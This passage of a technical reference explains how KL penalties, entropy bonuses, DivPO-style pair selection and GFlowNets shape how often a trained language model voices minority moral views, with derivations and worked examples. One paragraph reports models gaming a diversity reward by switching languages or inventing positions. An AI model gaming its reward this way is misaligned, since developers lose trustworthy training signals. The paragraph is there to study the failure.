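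In participatory datasets such as PRISM, which supplied the prompts for several earlier experiments, people in many countries choose what to ask a model and rate its answers. These data can show which answers different groups prefer. They contain much less of the participants' own moral reasoning, so they are more useful for preference training than as a source of moral arguments.

Translation is another way to expand the data. *SMOL* (2025) provides professional translations for 115 under-represented languages. But a translation carries over the opinions of the original text, so it adds text in a language without adding its speakers' views. *SMOL* warns that better translation systems could put more AI-generated text in these languages on the web, which would contaminate later crawls.

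Having a model write the missing texts by telling it to answer as, say, a 75-year-old from Japan is likely to produce caricatures. When Benkler and colleagues gave such instructions to an OpenAI model from 2022, its answers became more traditional as the supposed speaker's age increased, whereas real survey answers became slightly less traditional with age. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) tested small models on moral attitudes in different countries and found far less variation than in real surveys. Larger models may do better, but the recent result for Japan suggests that the problem persists.

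Some communities may not want a developer to have their text. A person who explains a religious rule to neighbours on a local forum has not agreed to represent that religion in a commercial chatbot. When a group is smaller, a developer has to rely more on each member's writing, and others can more easily recognise who wrote it.

Anchoring also preserves hateful text at whatever rate it occurs, and giving extra weight to everything rare would amplify it. Zhou and colleagues had five older models answer the World Values Survey. The models furthest from WEIRD values were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights, such as agreeing that a husband should always know where his wife is. The models also differed in age, size and safety training, so this does not show that diverse data cause such answers. Other language models judged the violations, with 91% accuracy in a manual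 check, so their errors could account for a difference this small.

A developer has to decide which rare texts to leave out, and a list of banned words is a poor guide. Filtering by such a list can keep an argument that women should not be allowed to vote and remove a woman's account of the abuse she suffered.

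## How reward, the KL penalty and entropy terms set the share of each view

Even if the people who judge a model's answers represent the public perfectly, the trained model may not express views in the same proportions. The usual objective for turning their judgements into probabilities can make a clear majority nearly unanimous. If 80% of annotators prefer one view and 20% prefer another, a model that fully optimizes this objective may express the second view in only one answer in a million.

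### The optimum of KL-regularised training

For a single prompt, let $r_i$ be the reward of answer $i$, $q_i$ its probability under the reference model and $p_i$ its probability under the new model. RLHF with a KL penalty maximises

$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The probabilities must sum to one, which adds a constant $\lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier) when the derivative is set to zero:

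$$r_i - \beta \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} - \beta + \lambda = 0$$

Only $r_i$ and $p_i/q_i$ differ between answers, so $\log(p_i/q_i)$ must equal $r_i/\beta$ plus a constant. The optimum is therefore

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

DPO aims at the same optimum. As the title of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* suggests, the formula resembles the updating of a belief: the reference model supplies the prior and the reward supplies the evidence. For two answers A and B, the denominator cancels:

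$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Suppose annotators prefer view A to view B by 80 to 20. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for reward models, then sets the reward gap to $\ln(80/20) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. If the reference model expresses the two views equally often, a KL penalty weight of $\beta = 1$ gives odds of 4 to 1 in favor of A, the same as the annotators' proportions. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one.

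The smaller value of $\beta$ is the realistic one, since Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows the formula's results for other majorities, again with an evenly split reference model.

| Annotators' preference | Minority view, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
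|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 49% | 48% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 55 to 45 | 45% | 40% | 12% | 1 in 500 million |
| 80 to 20 | 20% | 5.9% | 1 in a million | practically 0 |

Real training often stops well short of the optimum. Bhatia and colleagues found that PPO with a KL penalty hardly changed most stances, even when the preference pairs were one-sided. The formula gives the optimum, which the model approaches with further training on the same objective.

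### Why the penalty does not anchor a model to people

The KL penalty measures distance from the reference model and contains no information about what people think. With a very large $\beta$, the trained model keeps the reference model's shares. With $\beta = 1$ and the same 80 to 20 preference, the trained model expresses view A in 17% of its answers if the reference model does so in 5%, and in 98.7% if the reference model does so in 95%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the trained model's shares match the annotators' preferences only if $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives every answer the same probability, which no real language model does.

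If the reference model assigns zero probability to a view, the optimal policy will too, however highly annotators rate that view. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

A small $\beta$ can rescue a rare view, but only if the reward favours it. Suppose the reference model expresses view A once in 10,000 answers. At $\beta = 1$, the 80 to 20 preference raises it to about four in 10,000. At $\beta = 0.1$ it becomes the default, with 99% of answers. The two views are equally common only near $\beta = 0.15$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the general condition for such a tie:

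$$\beta = \frac{r_A - r_B}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(B) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}$$

In a small simulation, they predicted that the favoured answer would change at $\beta \approx 0.132$, and it changed between 0.15 and 0.10. In such cases $\beta$ mostly determines which view dominates, and both views are common only within a narrow range of values.

### A reference model that changes every round

In repeated self-training, the developer may use the latest model as the next reference, as some current methods do deliberately. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, 2026) includes a scheme that updates the reference iteratively. If the reward stays the same, its effects compound as they do in repeated curation, and $t$ rounds with penalty $\beta$ have the same optimum as one round with penalty $\beta/t$. This is equivalent to counting the same evidence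 again in every round of belief updating. With $\beta = 1$, the 80 to 20 preference gives the preferred view a share of 80% after one round, 94% after two and 99.9% after five. After ten rounds the odds are about a million to one, the same as after one round with $\beta = 0.1$.

With a fixed reference model, perfect training gives 80% in every round. A developer could also split the penalty between the original model and the latest one. If the original receives a share $a$ of the penalty, the odds settle at the level a single round with penalty $a\beta$ would produce. In the example, the minority view settles at 5.9% with a half share, but falls to one in a million with a tenth share.

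The KL penalty ties a model to human views only as far as the reference model reflects them. A fixed reference that lost a view during long self-training does not help preserve that view. Human text can help indirectly if the developer uses it to train a better reference.

### Why common settings favour a single answer

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimum of the objective often has low diversity, so better optimisation will not prevent the loss. With $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a common value, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that started with the same probability. An ordinary scoring model could easily score one answer 0.1 higher because it is slightly longer.

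When two answers get the same reward, the odds between them stay as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$, so equal rewards do not restore balance. Suppose a judge gives full marks to any well-argued answer about eating meat. A view that makes up 1% of the reference model's well-argued answers will still make up 1% of them at the optimum.

In practice, even that 1% can disappear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both equally. Across several values of $\beta$, all but one of the runs with the standard objective ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the original model preferred. The optimum cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, so chance during training must also have affected the outcome.

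*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another reason why training might miss the optimum. If a model cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, a small $\beta$ pushes it towards policies that concentrate on very few of the acceptable answers. Dropping a view that makes up half the reference model's answers adds 0.69 to the KL divergence, which lowers the objective by only 0.0007 when $\beta = 0.001$. Dropping the view therefore raises the objective overall if doing so increases the share of acceptable answers by even a tenth of a percentage point.

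GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward to cancel the reference model's preference. They pick a good answer $z$ that the reference model finds likely, and give every answer $y$ whose reward exceeds a threshold the new reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

With this reward, the optimal policy gives all good answers the same probability. In the number task, many runs with this reward produced 1 and 2 almost equally often.

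The method also helped with open-ended prompts, though not on every measure. The better of its two versions raised Qwen3-1.7B's average number of distinct kinds of answer to 4.6, compared with 4.0 before training and about 3.9 after two standard methods. Wording variety also rose. But embedding distance was 0.19, the same as with the standard methods and below the original 0.22. On moral questions, the protection would depend on the threshold, so arguments against eating meat would get no help if a judge scored them just below it.

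### Matching the annotators' proportions

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would reproduce the annotators' proportions exactly. They replaced the KL penalty with an unknown function $R(p)$ of an answer's probability and maximised $\sum_i p_i\,(r_i + R(p_i))$. At the optimum,

$$r_i + R(p_i) + p_i R'(p_i) + \lambda = 0$$

Matching requires $p_i$ to be proportional to $e^{r_i}$, so $r_i$ must equal $\log p_i$ plus a constant. Inserting this and differentiating gives

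$$p\,R''(p) + 2R'(p) + \frac{1}{p} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R(p) = -\log p + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{p}$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not affect the optimum. The average of $-\log p$ is the entropy $H$, which is higher when probability is spread over more answers. Therefore, the only penalty of this type that matches the annotators is an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 and no reference model. In the example, it gives an 80 to 20 split from any starting point.

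Without the reference model, however, nothing keeps the output readable, because an entropy bonus rewards a model for spreading probability over all possible strings of tokens, and most of these are nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, this way, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. They therefore used the entropy bonus only for answers that were reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. This restores fluent text, but the bonus no longer helps views that are very unlikely under the reference model.

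They tested this version with PPO on Llama-2-7B, using a dataset of 112,000 training examples. For pairs of answers, they used KL divergence to measure the mismatch between the language model's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences. With $\beta = 1$, the mismatch fell from 2.23 under the standard penalty to 1.57 under the new one. For OPT-1.3B it fell from 1.16 to 0.68.

A mismatch of 1.57 is still large. If the reward model preferred one answer by 80 to 20, a language model that always gave the preferred answer would have a mismatch of 0.22, and one that always gave the other answer would have a mismatch of 1.61. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length contributes to such mismatches, because a longer answer's probability is the product of more token probabilities and so is usually much lower. The test compared individual texts and did not measure how often the model expressed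 each moral view.

### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

The KL penalty combines two terms. One rewards entropy, and the other, cross-entropy, penalises text that the reference model finds unlikely. Slocum and colleagues give them separate weights, $\alpha$ for entropy and $\beta$ for the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

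The ordinary KL penalty is the case $\alpha = \beta$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ reproduces the 80 to 20 split if the reference model expresses both views equally often. If the reference model expresses the minority view in only 1% of answers, its share after training is 13.6%, compared with 0.25% under an ordinary penalty with $\beta = 1$.

The size of $\alpha$ matters more than whether an entropy bonus is used at all. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no reference term, the odds are again a million to one. Slocum and colleagues note that entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning are usually orders of magnitude smaller than theirs.

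They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preference data for 5,000 steps, using their DPO version of the method. The model trained with ordinary DPO often reused the same name and family relationship when asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 added variety but also produced many non-words. Setting $\alpha$ to twice $\beta$ added similar variety with much less damage, because it flattens the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens.

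This setting would not necessarily protect a moral minority. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling $\alpha$ to 0.2 changes the odds in the example from a million to one to about 1,000 to one. Full proportionality needs $\alpha = 1$, but Slocum and colleagues found that quality began to decline at high values of $\alpha$, and they recommend a compromise. They rely on the proof to argue that the method can represent views proportionally, while the experiments they highlight cover varied chat responses, difficult mathematics and calibrated answers to multiple-choice questions.

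They also give a reason to favour majorities in some cases. Annotators disagreed on 37% of comparisons in their dataset, and much of this may have been noise. If one annotator in five misread a question about arithmetic, the model should not give the wrong answer a fifth of the time. But a 20% minority on abortion may hold a considered view. Using a single $\alpha$ for all prompts treats both cases alike. Xiao and colleagues likewise want matching only where no single answer is correct, so a developer would have to decide which moral questions are open.

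*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) turns the problem around by maximising entropy while requiring a minimum level of quality. Without a reference term, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\lambda r(x,y')}}$$

where $\lambda$ now depends on how strict the requirement is. In the two-view example, let the minority view have a reward of zero. If the model must achieve 95% of the highest possible reward, it can express the minority view in at most 5% of its answers. A requirement of 99% lowers this to 1%. The quality standard therefore also limits the minority's share whenever the scoring model mistakes an unpopular view for a poor answer. According to the paper, whether removing the reference model helps often depends on how good that model was.

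### Other measures of distance

Another approach keeps the reference model but measures distance from it differently. The ordinary penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, is called reverse KL. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, becomes infinite if the new model never gives an answer that the reference model sometimes gives, so researchers often expect it to preserve variety. Both are f-divergences, a family of measures that Wang and colleagues (2023; not the group that studied political slant) introduced into preference training.

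GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for forward KL:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. The table compares this with the other objectives in the 80 to 20 example. The figures follow from the formulas and assume one text per view and perfect training.

| Objective | Minority view, even reference | Minority view, 1% in reference |
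|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, β = 1 | 20% | 0.25% |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| Forward KL, β = 0.1 | 3.5% | 0.07% |
| Preference matching | 20% | 20% |
| Separate weights, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 20% | 13.6% |
| Entropy with 95% of the highest reward | 5% | 5% |

Forward KL reduces the minority's share far less than reverse KL at the same $\beta$, because the share falls roughly in proportion to $\beta$ instead of exponentially. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that forward KL can still concentrate nearly all probability on one answer, and that it also keeps the reference model's proportions when rewards are equal. It doesn't solve the problem of a moving reference either. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an even split at the start, a second round would reduce the minority view from 3.5% to 0.23%. Xiao and colleagues show that no f-divergence removes the reference model's influence.

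Researchers are still studying alternatives, mainly for problems with checkable answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that a different divergence can stop reasoning models from losing solutions they could previously find. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a penalty that compares the new and reference models only on their correct answers. In a small simulation, this penalty preserved the mix of correct answers better than an entropy bonus, forward KL or reverse KL did at similar accuracy. To apply it to moral questions, someone would first have to decide which answers count as correct, and the penalty would then preserve the reference model's mix of those answers.

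### How one view can satisfy an entropy bonus

The table treats each view as a single text, but a model can express the same view in countless ways. The entropy of its answers has two parts:

$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{position}) + \sum_{s} P(s)\, H(\text{text} \mid s)$$

The first part measures how evenly the answers divide among positions $s$, and the second measures how varied the texts are within each position. An entropy bonus rewards both equally. A model that defends meat-eating in 1,000 equally likely ways therefore has a higher entropy ($\ln 1000$, or 6.9) than one that divides its answers evenly between defending and condemning it, with ten equally likely phrasings for each ($\ln 20$, or 3.0).

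Splitting answers evenly between two positions adds at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the entropy, and making the text slightly longer can add as much. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment with Llama-2-7B, the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens under the entropy bonus, while the reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. These entropy figures appear to be per-token averages. If so, total entropy rose from about 113 to 201 because the answers were longer, even though each token became more predictable.

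A bonus can even make a view rarer. Suppose a reference model divides its answers evenly between two views with equal rewards, but spreads one view over 1,000 phrasings and the other over ten. The method of Slocum and colleagues, with $\alpha = 2\beta$, reduces the second view from 50% to 9%, because it flattens the probabilities of individual phrasings and so favours the view with more of them. The reward of GX-Chen and colleagues has the same weakness, since it equalises the probabilities of good texts rather than those of positions.

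The Olmo 3 models likewise combined more varied wording with narrower meaning, although Karouzos and colleagues did not test an entropy bonus.

A developer could avoid the problem by labelling positions and rewarding entropy over the labels. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a related change, dividing an outcome's reward by its current probability so that rarer outcomes count for more. If each outcome were a moral position, rephrasing a common view would receive no extra reward. The model would then sample positions in proportion to their reward, which is the aim of GFlowNets. A developer could also choose more diverse preference pairs or set a target share for each position.

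### Models that are too varied

More variety is not always better. If 95% of people hold one view and 5% hold another, an entropy bonus with a weight of 2 and no reference term gives the minority view 19% of the answers.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured errors in both directions. Their measure is the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt agree, divided by the same probability for people:

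$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

where $q$ is the model's distribution and $p$ the human one. A ratio above 1 means that the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means that it is too varied. For code, they replaced exact agreement with structural similarity.

Four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters answered questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Before fine-tuning, three had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, meaning their answers were too uniform, and the fourth had a median ratio close to 1. On programming problems, however, two of the four produced more varied solutions than people did.

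Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median was within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on small datasets could move a ratio away from 1. On the American General Social Survey, the model whose ratio began near 1 rose to 2.22 before moving back towards 1. Chance errors help to explain this, because they make a model too uniform on average even if its errors in each answer's probability cancel out across repeated training runs.

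These results favour plain imitation of representative human answers over an entropy bonus of arbitrary size, at least for survey questions. A ratio of 1 does not guarantee that each view has the right share, because a model that reversed a 95 to 5 split would also score exactly 1. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also checked total variation distance, and its median fell from 0.32–0.76 before fine-tuning to 0.06–0.11 afterwards. Neither measure changes much when a very rare view is lost. Dropping a position that 1% of people hold raises the ratio only to 1.02.

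## Choosing preference pairs for diversity

A developer can also keep the DPO objective and change the preference pairs the model trains on. Self-training with DPO usually takes the highest-scoring answer to a prompt as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. If the reward model scores arguments against eating meat slightly lower than arguments for it, the chosen answer will usually defend eating meat, even when the model also generated good arguments against it. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an unusual answer from among the good ones as the chosen answer.

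### How DivPO picks a pair

Their method, DivPO, takes these steps for every prompt:

1. The current model writes a pool of answers.
2. A reward model gives each answer a score $s$.
3. The developer forms a high-scoring and a low-scoring set. A setting $\rho$ fixes how far each set reaches into the range between the lowest and highest scores:

$$\text{high: } s \ge s_{\max} - \rho\,(s_{\max} - s_{\min}) \qquad \text{low: } s \le s_{\min} + \rho\,(s_{\max} - s_{\min})$$

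4. The most unusual answer in the high set becomes the chosen answer, and the least unusual one in the low set becomes the rejected answer.
5. The model trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, using $\beta = 0.1$.

With $\rho = 0$ this is DPO on the best and worst answers. With $\rho = 50\%$ every answer belongs to one of the sets.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried three criteria for how unusual an answer is. The first is the model's own probability: an answer $y$ is more unusual the higher $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is. The second is word frequency, which favours answers whose words rarely occur in the rest of the set. The third is the judgment of a larger language model, which picks the most and least unique answers after being told to consider unique words, word rarity and phrase structure. None of the three specifically measures the position an answer takes.

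### Results on personas and stories

The first task was to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Every correctly formatted answer received the same reward, so these answers differed only on the diversity criterion. The original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. On average across the three attributes, 24% of the values in its valid answers were distinct. Ordinary DPO lowered this to 20%, and DivPO raised it to about 45%.

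The gap was wider in online training, the version closest to repeated self-training, where the model generates a new pool at every step. Only 8.5% of values were different with online DPO, compared with 54% with online DivPO using the word-frequency criterion, at similar quality.

In the second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. The table shows results for the probability criterion. The win rate is how often a reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

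| Training | Different words in 16 answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.8 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 40% |

At $\rho = 30\%$, DivPO produced 75% more distinct words than DPO, and its average reward was about 6% lower. This gain in diversity was measured on five-word lists, although the paper's summary calls it an increase in "story diversity". When the original model wrote paragraph-long stories from these lists, the stories based on DivPO lists contained only 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO lists.

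Length can also distort which answers count as unusual. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse, not Short*, applied DivPO's selection to five-sentence stories and found that the chosen stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. They recommend pairing only answers that differ in length by at most five words. On moral questions, a bias toward shorter answers could disadvantage positions that take longer to explain, such as "eating meat is acceptable only if the animal lived well and nothing else was available".

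### Weighting pairs and rewards by difference

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep all the preference pairs but weight some more heavily than others. They multiply each pair's DPO loss by $\delta$, the chosen answer's average embedding distance from the other answers to the same prompt, rescaled so that the most typical answer usually gets a weight of zero. Their data were stories from a Reddit writing forum, and the chosen story in each pair was the one with more upvotes.

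Five of the paper's authors compared sets of four summarized stories without knowing which model had written which set. They judged the weighted model's set more diverse than GPT-4o's in every comparison, and more diverse than ordinary DPO's in 62% (DPO's won 26%). They also preferred its best story to DPO's by 50% to 34%, but this difference was not statistically significant. In a separate automatic comparison, the weighted method produced more variety than DivPO, usually at slightly lower quality.

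A calculation made for this reference applies such weights to the earlier example of an 80 to 20 preference for view A over view B, with an evenly split reference model. If pairs won by each view carry weights $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$, the weighted loss is lowest when the odds of A against B are

$$\left(\frac{4\,\delta_A}{\delta_B}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal weights, the odds are a million to one in favor of A, as before. If B has twice A's weight, the odds fall to about 1,000 to one, and if B has four times A's weight, the two views are equally common. At five times, 90% of the answers express B. The weights could therefore protect a minority view, but only a narrow range of them would keep both views common, and the method isn't designed to keep the weights in that range.

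*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers, and a classifier groups those with the same meaning. An answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other answers outside its group. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Answers count as distinct if they differ in meaning, and quality is the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

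| Training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.28 | 32% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 49% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 44% |
| Quality × unusual wording | 3.59 | 54% |
| Quality × unusual meaning | 5.49 | 55% |

Rewarding unusual meaning gave the best quality and restored the variety that quality-only training had removed. Rewarding unusual four-word sequences gave nearly the same quality but recovered less than half of the lost variety. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) also train for quality and variety of meaning together in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*.

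Variety can still shrink in features that the criterion does not cover. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories became more alike in their emotional arcs and types of opening even when training was designed to preserve diversity. An emotional arc, like a moral position, is a property of the whole text, and texts with different wording can share it.

### Six answers to one moral question

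Suppose a model writes six answers to "Is it wrong to eat meat?" and a reward model gives them the invented scores below. With $\rho = 30\%$, the high set contains answers that score at least 6.6, and the low set contains answers that score at most 3.4. Word frequency is the average number of times an answer's words occur in its set.

| Answer | Position | Score | Set | Word frequency | Answers in the set with this position |
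|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Eating meat is fine. | Fine | 9 | High | 1.75 | 2 |
| 2. Savour your steak without guilt. | Fine | 8 | High | 1.00 | 2 |
| 3. Eating meat is wrong. | Wrong | 7 | High | 1.75 | 1 |
| 4. Burgers rule, obviously. | Fine | 3 | Low | 1.00 | 2 |
| 5. Bacon tastes amazing, whatever. | Fine | 2 | Low | 1.00 | 2 |
| 6. Meat is wrong unless meat is hunted. | Wrong unless hunted | 1 | Low | 1.57 | 1 |

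The **wording criterion** chooses answer 2, which has the rarest words in the high set, and rejects answer 6, which has the most common words in the low set. Ordinary DPO would also reject answer 6 but would choose answer 1. The wording criterion has therefore replaced one defence of meat-eating with a more colourful one, and the model still learns to move away from answer 6, which holds the rarest position.

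**Stance criterion.** If the developer instead counts how many answers in each set share a position, answer 3 is the most unusual good answer and becomes the chosen one. Answers 4 and 5 tie as the least unusual, and the developer could reject answer 5 because it scores lower. The model then learns to condemn meat-eating more often.

The probability criterion would probably behave like the wording one, because a change of position can depend on one word, while colourful phrasing makes many words unlikely. If the model continues "Eating meat is" with "fine" 95% of the time and "wrong" 5% of the time, answer 3 is 19 times less likely than answer 1. But a sentence with four unexpected words, each with a probability of 5%, is 160,000 times less likely than one whose words are all nearly certain.

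Neither criterion can choose answer 6, because the chosen answer always comes from the high set. Even at $\rho = 50\%$, an answer scoring below the midpoint of 5 can only be used as the rejected answer. If the reward model had given answer 3 a score of 6 instead of 7, the high set would have contained only defences of meat-eating, and the stance criterion would have chosen one of them.

Multiplying quality by difference, as Li and colleagues do, has no such cut-off. If the groups were moral positions, answer 3 would keep its full score of 7, because all the other answers differ from it. Answer 1 would fall to 3.6, because only two of the other five do. Answer 6 would keep its score of 1, still below the average of 2.8, so training would make it rarer. But it would need a score of only about 3.2 to be above average, compared with 6.9 to enter DivPO's high set. (The threshold would rise from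 6.6 because the lowest score would then be answer 5's 2.)

### Why results on personas may not transfer

In the persona task, every name received the same reward, so rarity alone determined the choice. People who judge answers are more likely to object to a moral position than to a name or a story's subject, and their disagreement lowers the position's score before the diversity criterion applies. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) used ordinary DPO to train two small models on data containing majority and minority preferences. The models increasingly favoured the answers that the majority preferred. For minority preferences, they favoured the answer the minority had rejected from the start of training, and did so more strongly as training continued.

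A reward model that grades reasoning instead of agreement might treat positions more equally. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on moral dilemmas with such a reward model, which checked answers against detailed lists written by people. They report that high-scoring moral answers were closer together in meaning than high-scoring solutions to mathematics problems. If that holds generally, a set of high-scoring answers may contain few different positions to choose from. However, they illustrate this with maps of only six cases, and answers that look close in meaning can still take opposite stances.

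The pool may also lack a position altogether. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) sampled sets of four answers to everyday requests from 21 models. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values, such as religious ones, and 30% included one that put economic and physical security first. Raising the temperature did not reliably help. Asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%. A developer could use such a prompt to build DivPO's pool, but the reward model would still have to score the added answers highly enough.

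### Viewpoint as the diversity criterion

None of the DivPO-style experiments above used moral position to choose between separate answers. The closest study, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026), rewards a model for covering several viewpoints within one answer. The model lists perspectives on a situation, and a similarity model matches them one to one with a reference list. Most of the reward depends on the share of reference perspectives covered, and a smaller part on avoiding duplicates.

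A three-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 46.7 for agreement with the reference perspectives, compared with 27.2 for the untrained model when it was explicitly told to give several views. The gain was much smaller on a version of the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, where coverage rose from 0.33 to 0.36. The training may therefore have taught the model the style of its reference lists more than a general ability to find human viewpoints. A language model generated those lists and people then reviewed them, but Fu and colleagues warn that they may still favour the values of majority groups.

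When one answer includes several views, a defence of vegetarianism, for example, can be part of the chosen answer without being preferred over a defence of meat-eating. This does not help when a user asks for a single recommendation.

### Fringe and incoherent answers

A rule that picks the most unusual answer can favour a view far beyond its support among people. If a position makes up 1% of a model's good answers and is the rarest one, a stance criterion will choose it whenever it appears, which would be in 63% of high-scoring sets of 100 answers. Training on pairs from one fixed pool could then make the position the default. Bhatia and colleagues saw this happen to a rare stance on abortion when they used one-sided DPO pairs. Online training partly corrects this, because a position stops being unusual once it becomes common. But it also pushes the positions in the high-scoring set toward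 equal shares, so a view held by 5% of people might approach half of the answers.

For the same reason, if the reward model wrongly gives a high score to one incoherent answer in 100, a diversity criterion will repeatedly select such answers. In the five-word task, the win rate fell to 40% when DivPO drew on the whole pool. One of the stories that Chung and colleagues print is about a child who meets spirits while diving, although the prompt was about a frightened new king.

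Models can also learn to exploit the criterion. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual wording in mathematics, the model often switched to another language or added remarks about the problem's difficulty. On a moral question, a model could likewise earn the reward by inventing a position, since a stance criterion would rate a view that nobody holds as the rarest.

Comparing answers with positions that people hold gives some protection. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage raised the distinctness of the listed perspectives only from 97.7% to 99.0%, while agreement with the reference perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7. A developer using a stance criterion could therefore limit the high set to positions with documented human support, and have people read a sample of the chosen answers before training on them.

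## Sampling in proportion to reward with GFlowNets

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model trained to produce each possible output in proportion to its reward, so an answer with half the reward of another appears half as often. Unlike DivPO, it has no quality cut-off.

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced GFlowNets for designing drug molecules. A laboratory can test many molecules at once, and the program that scores them beforehand is only roughly accurate, so a varied batch of promising molecules is more useful than many near-copies of the top scorer.

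### Flow through a tree of texts

The method treats reward as water that flows from a single source, through every unfinished text, to the finished ones. Suppose that only three texts exist, with these invented rewards:

- "Meat is fine": 5
- "Meat is tasty": 3
- "Killing is wrong": 2

The source must supply 10 units. Eight of them pass through the first word "Meat" and two through "Killing", so the model should begin with "Meat" 80% of the time. After "Meat is", five of the eight units go to "fine". The model therefore writes "Meat is fine" with probability 0.8 × 5/8 = 0.5, which is that sentence's share of the total reward, whereas a model that simply maximised reward would write it every time.

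The same works for texts of any length, provided that the flow into each unfinished text equals the flow out of it. Let $F(s)$ be the flow through an unfinished text $s$, $R(y)$ the reward of the finished text $y$, and $Z$ the total reward of all texts. If the model picks each token in proportion to the flow behind it, the intermediate flows cancel:

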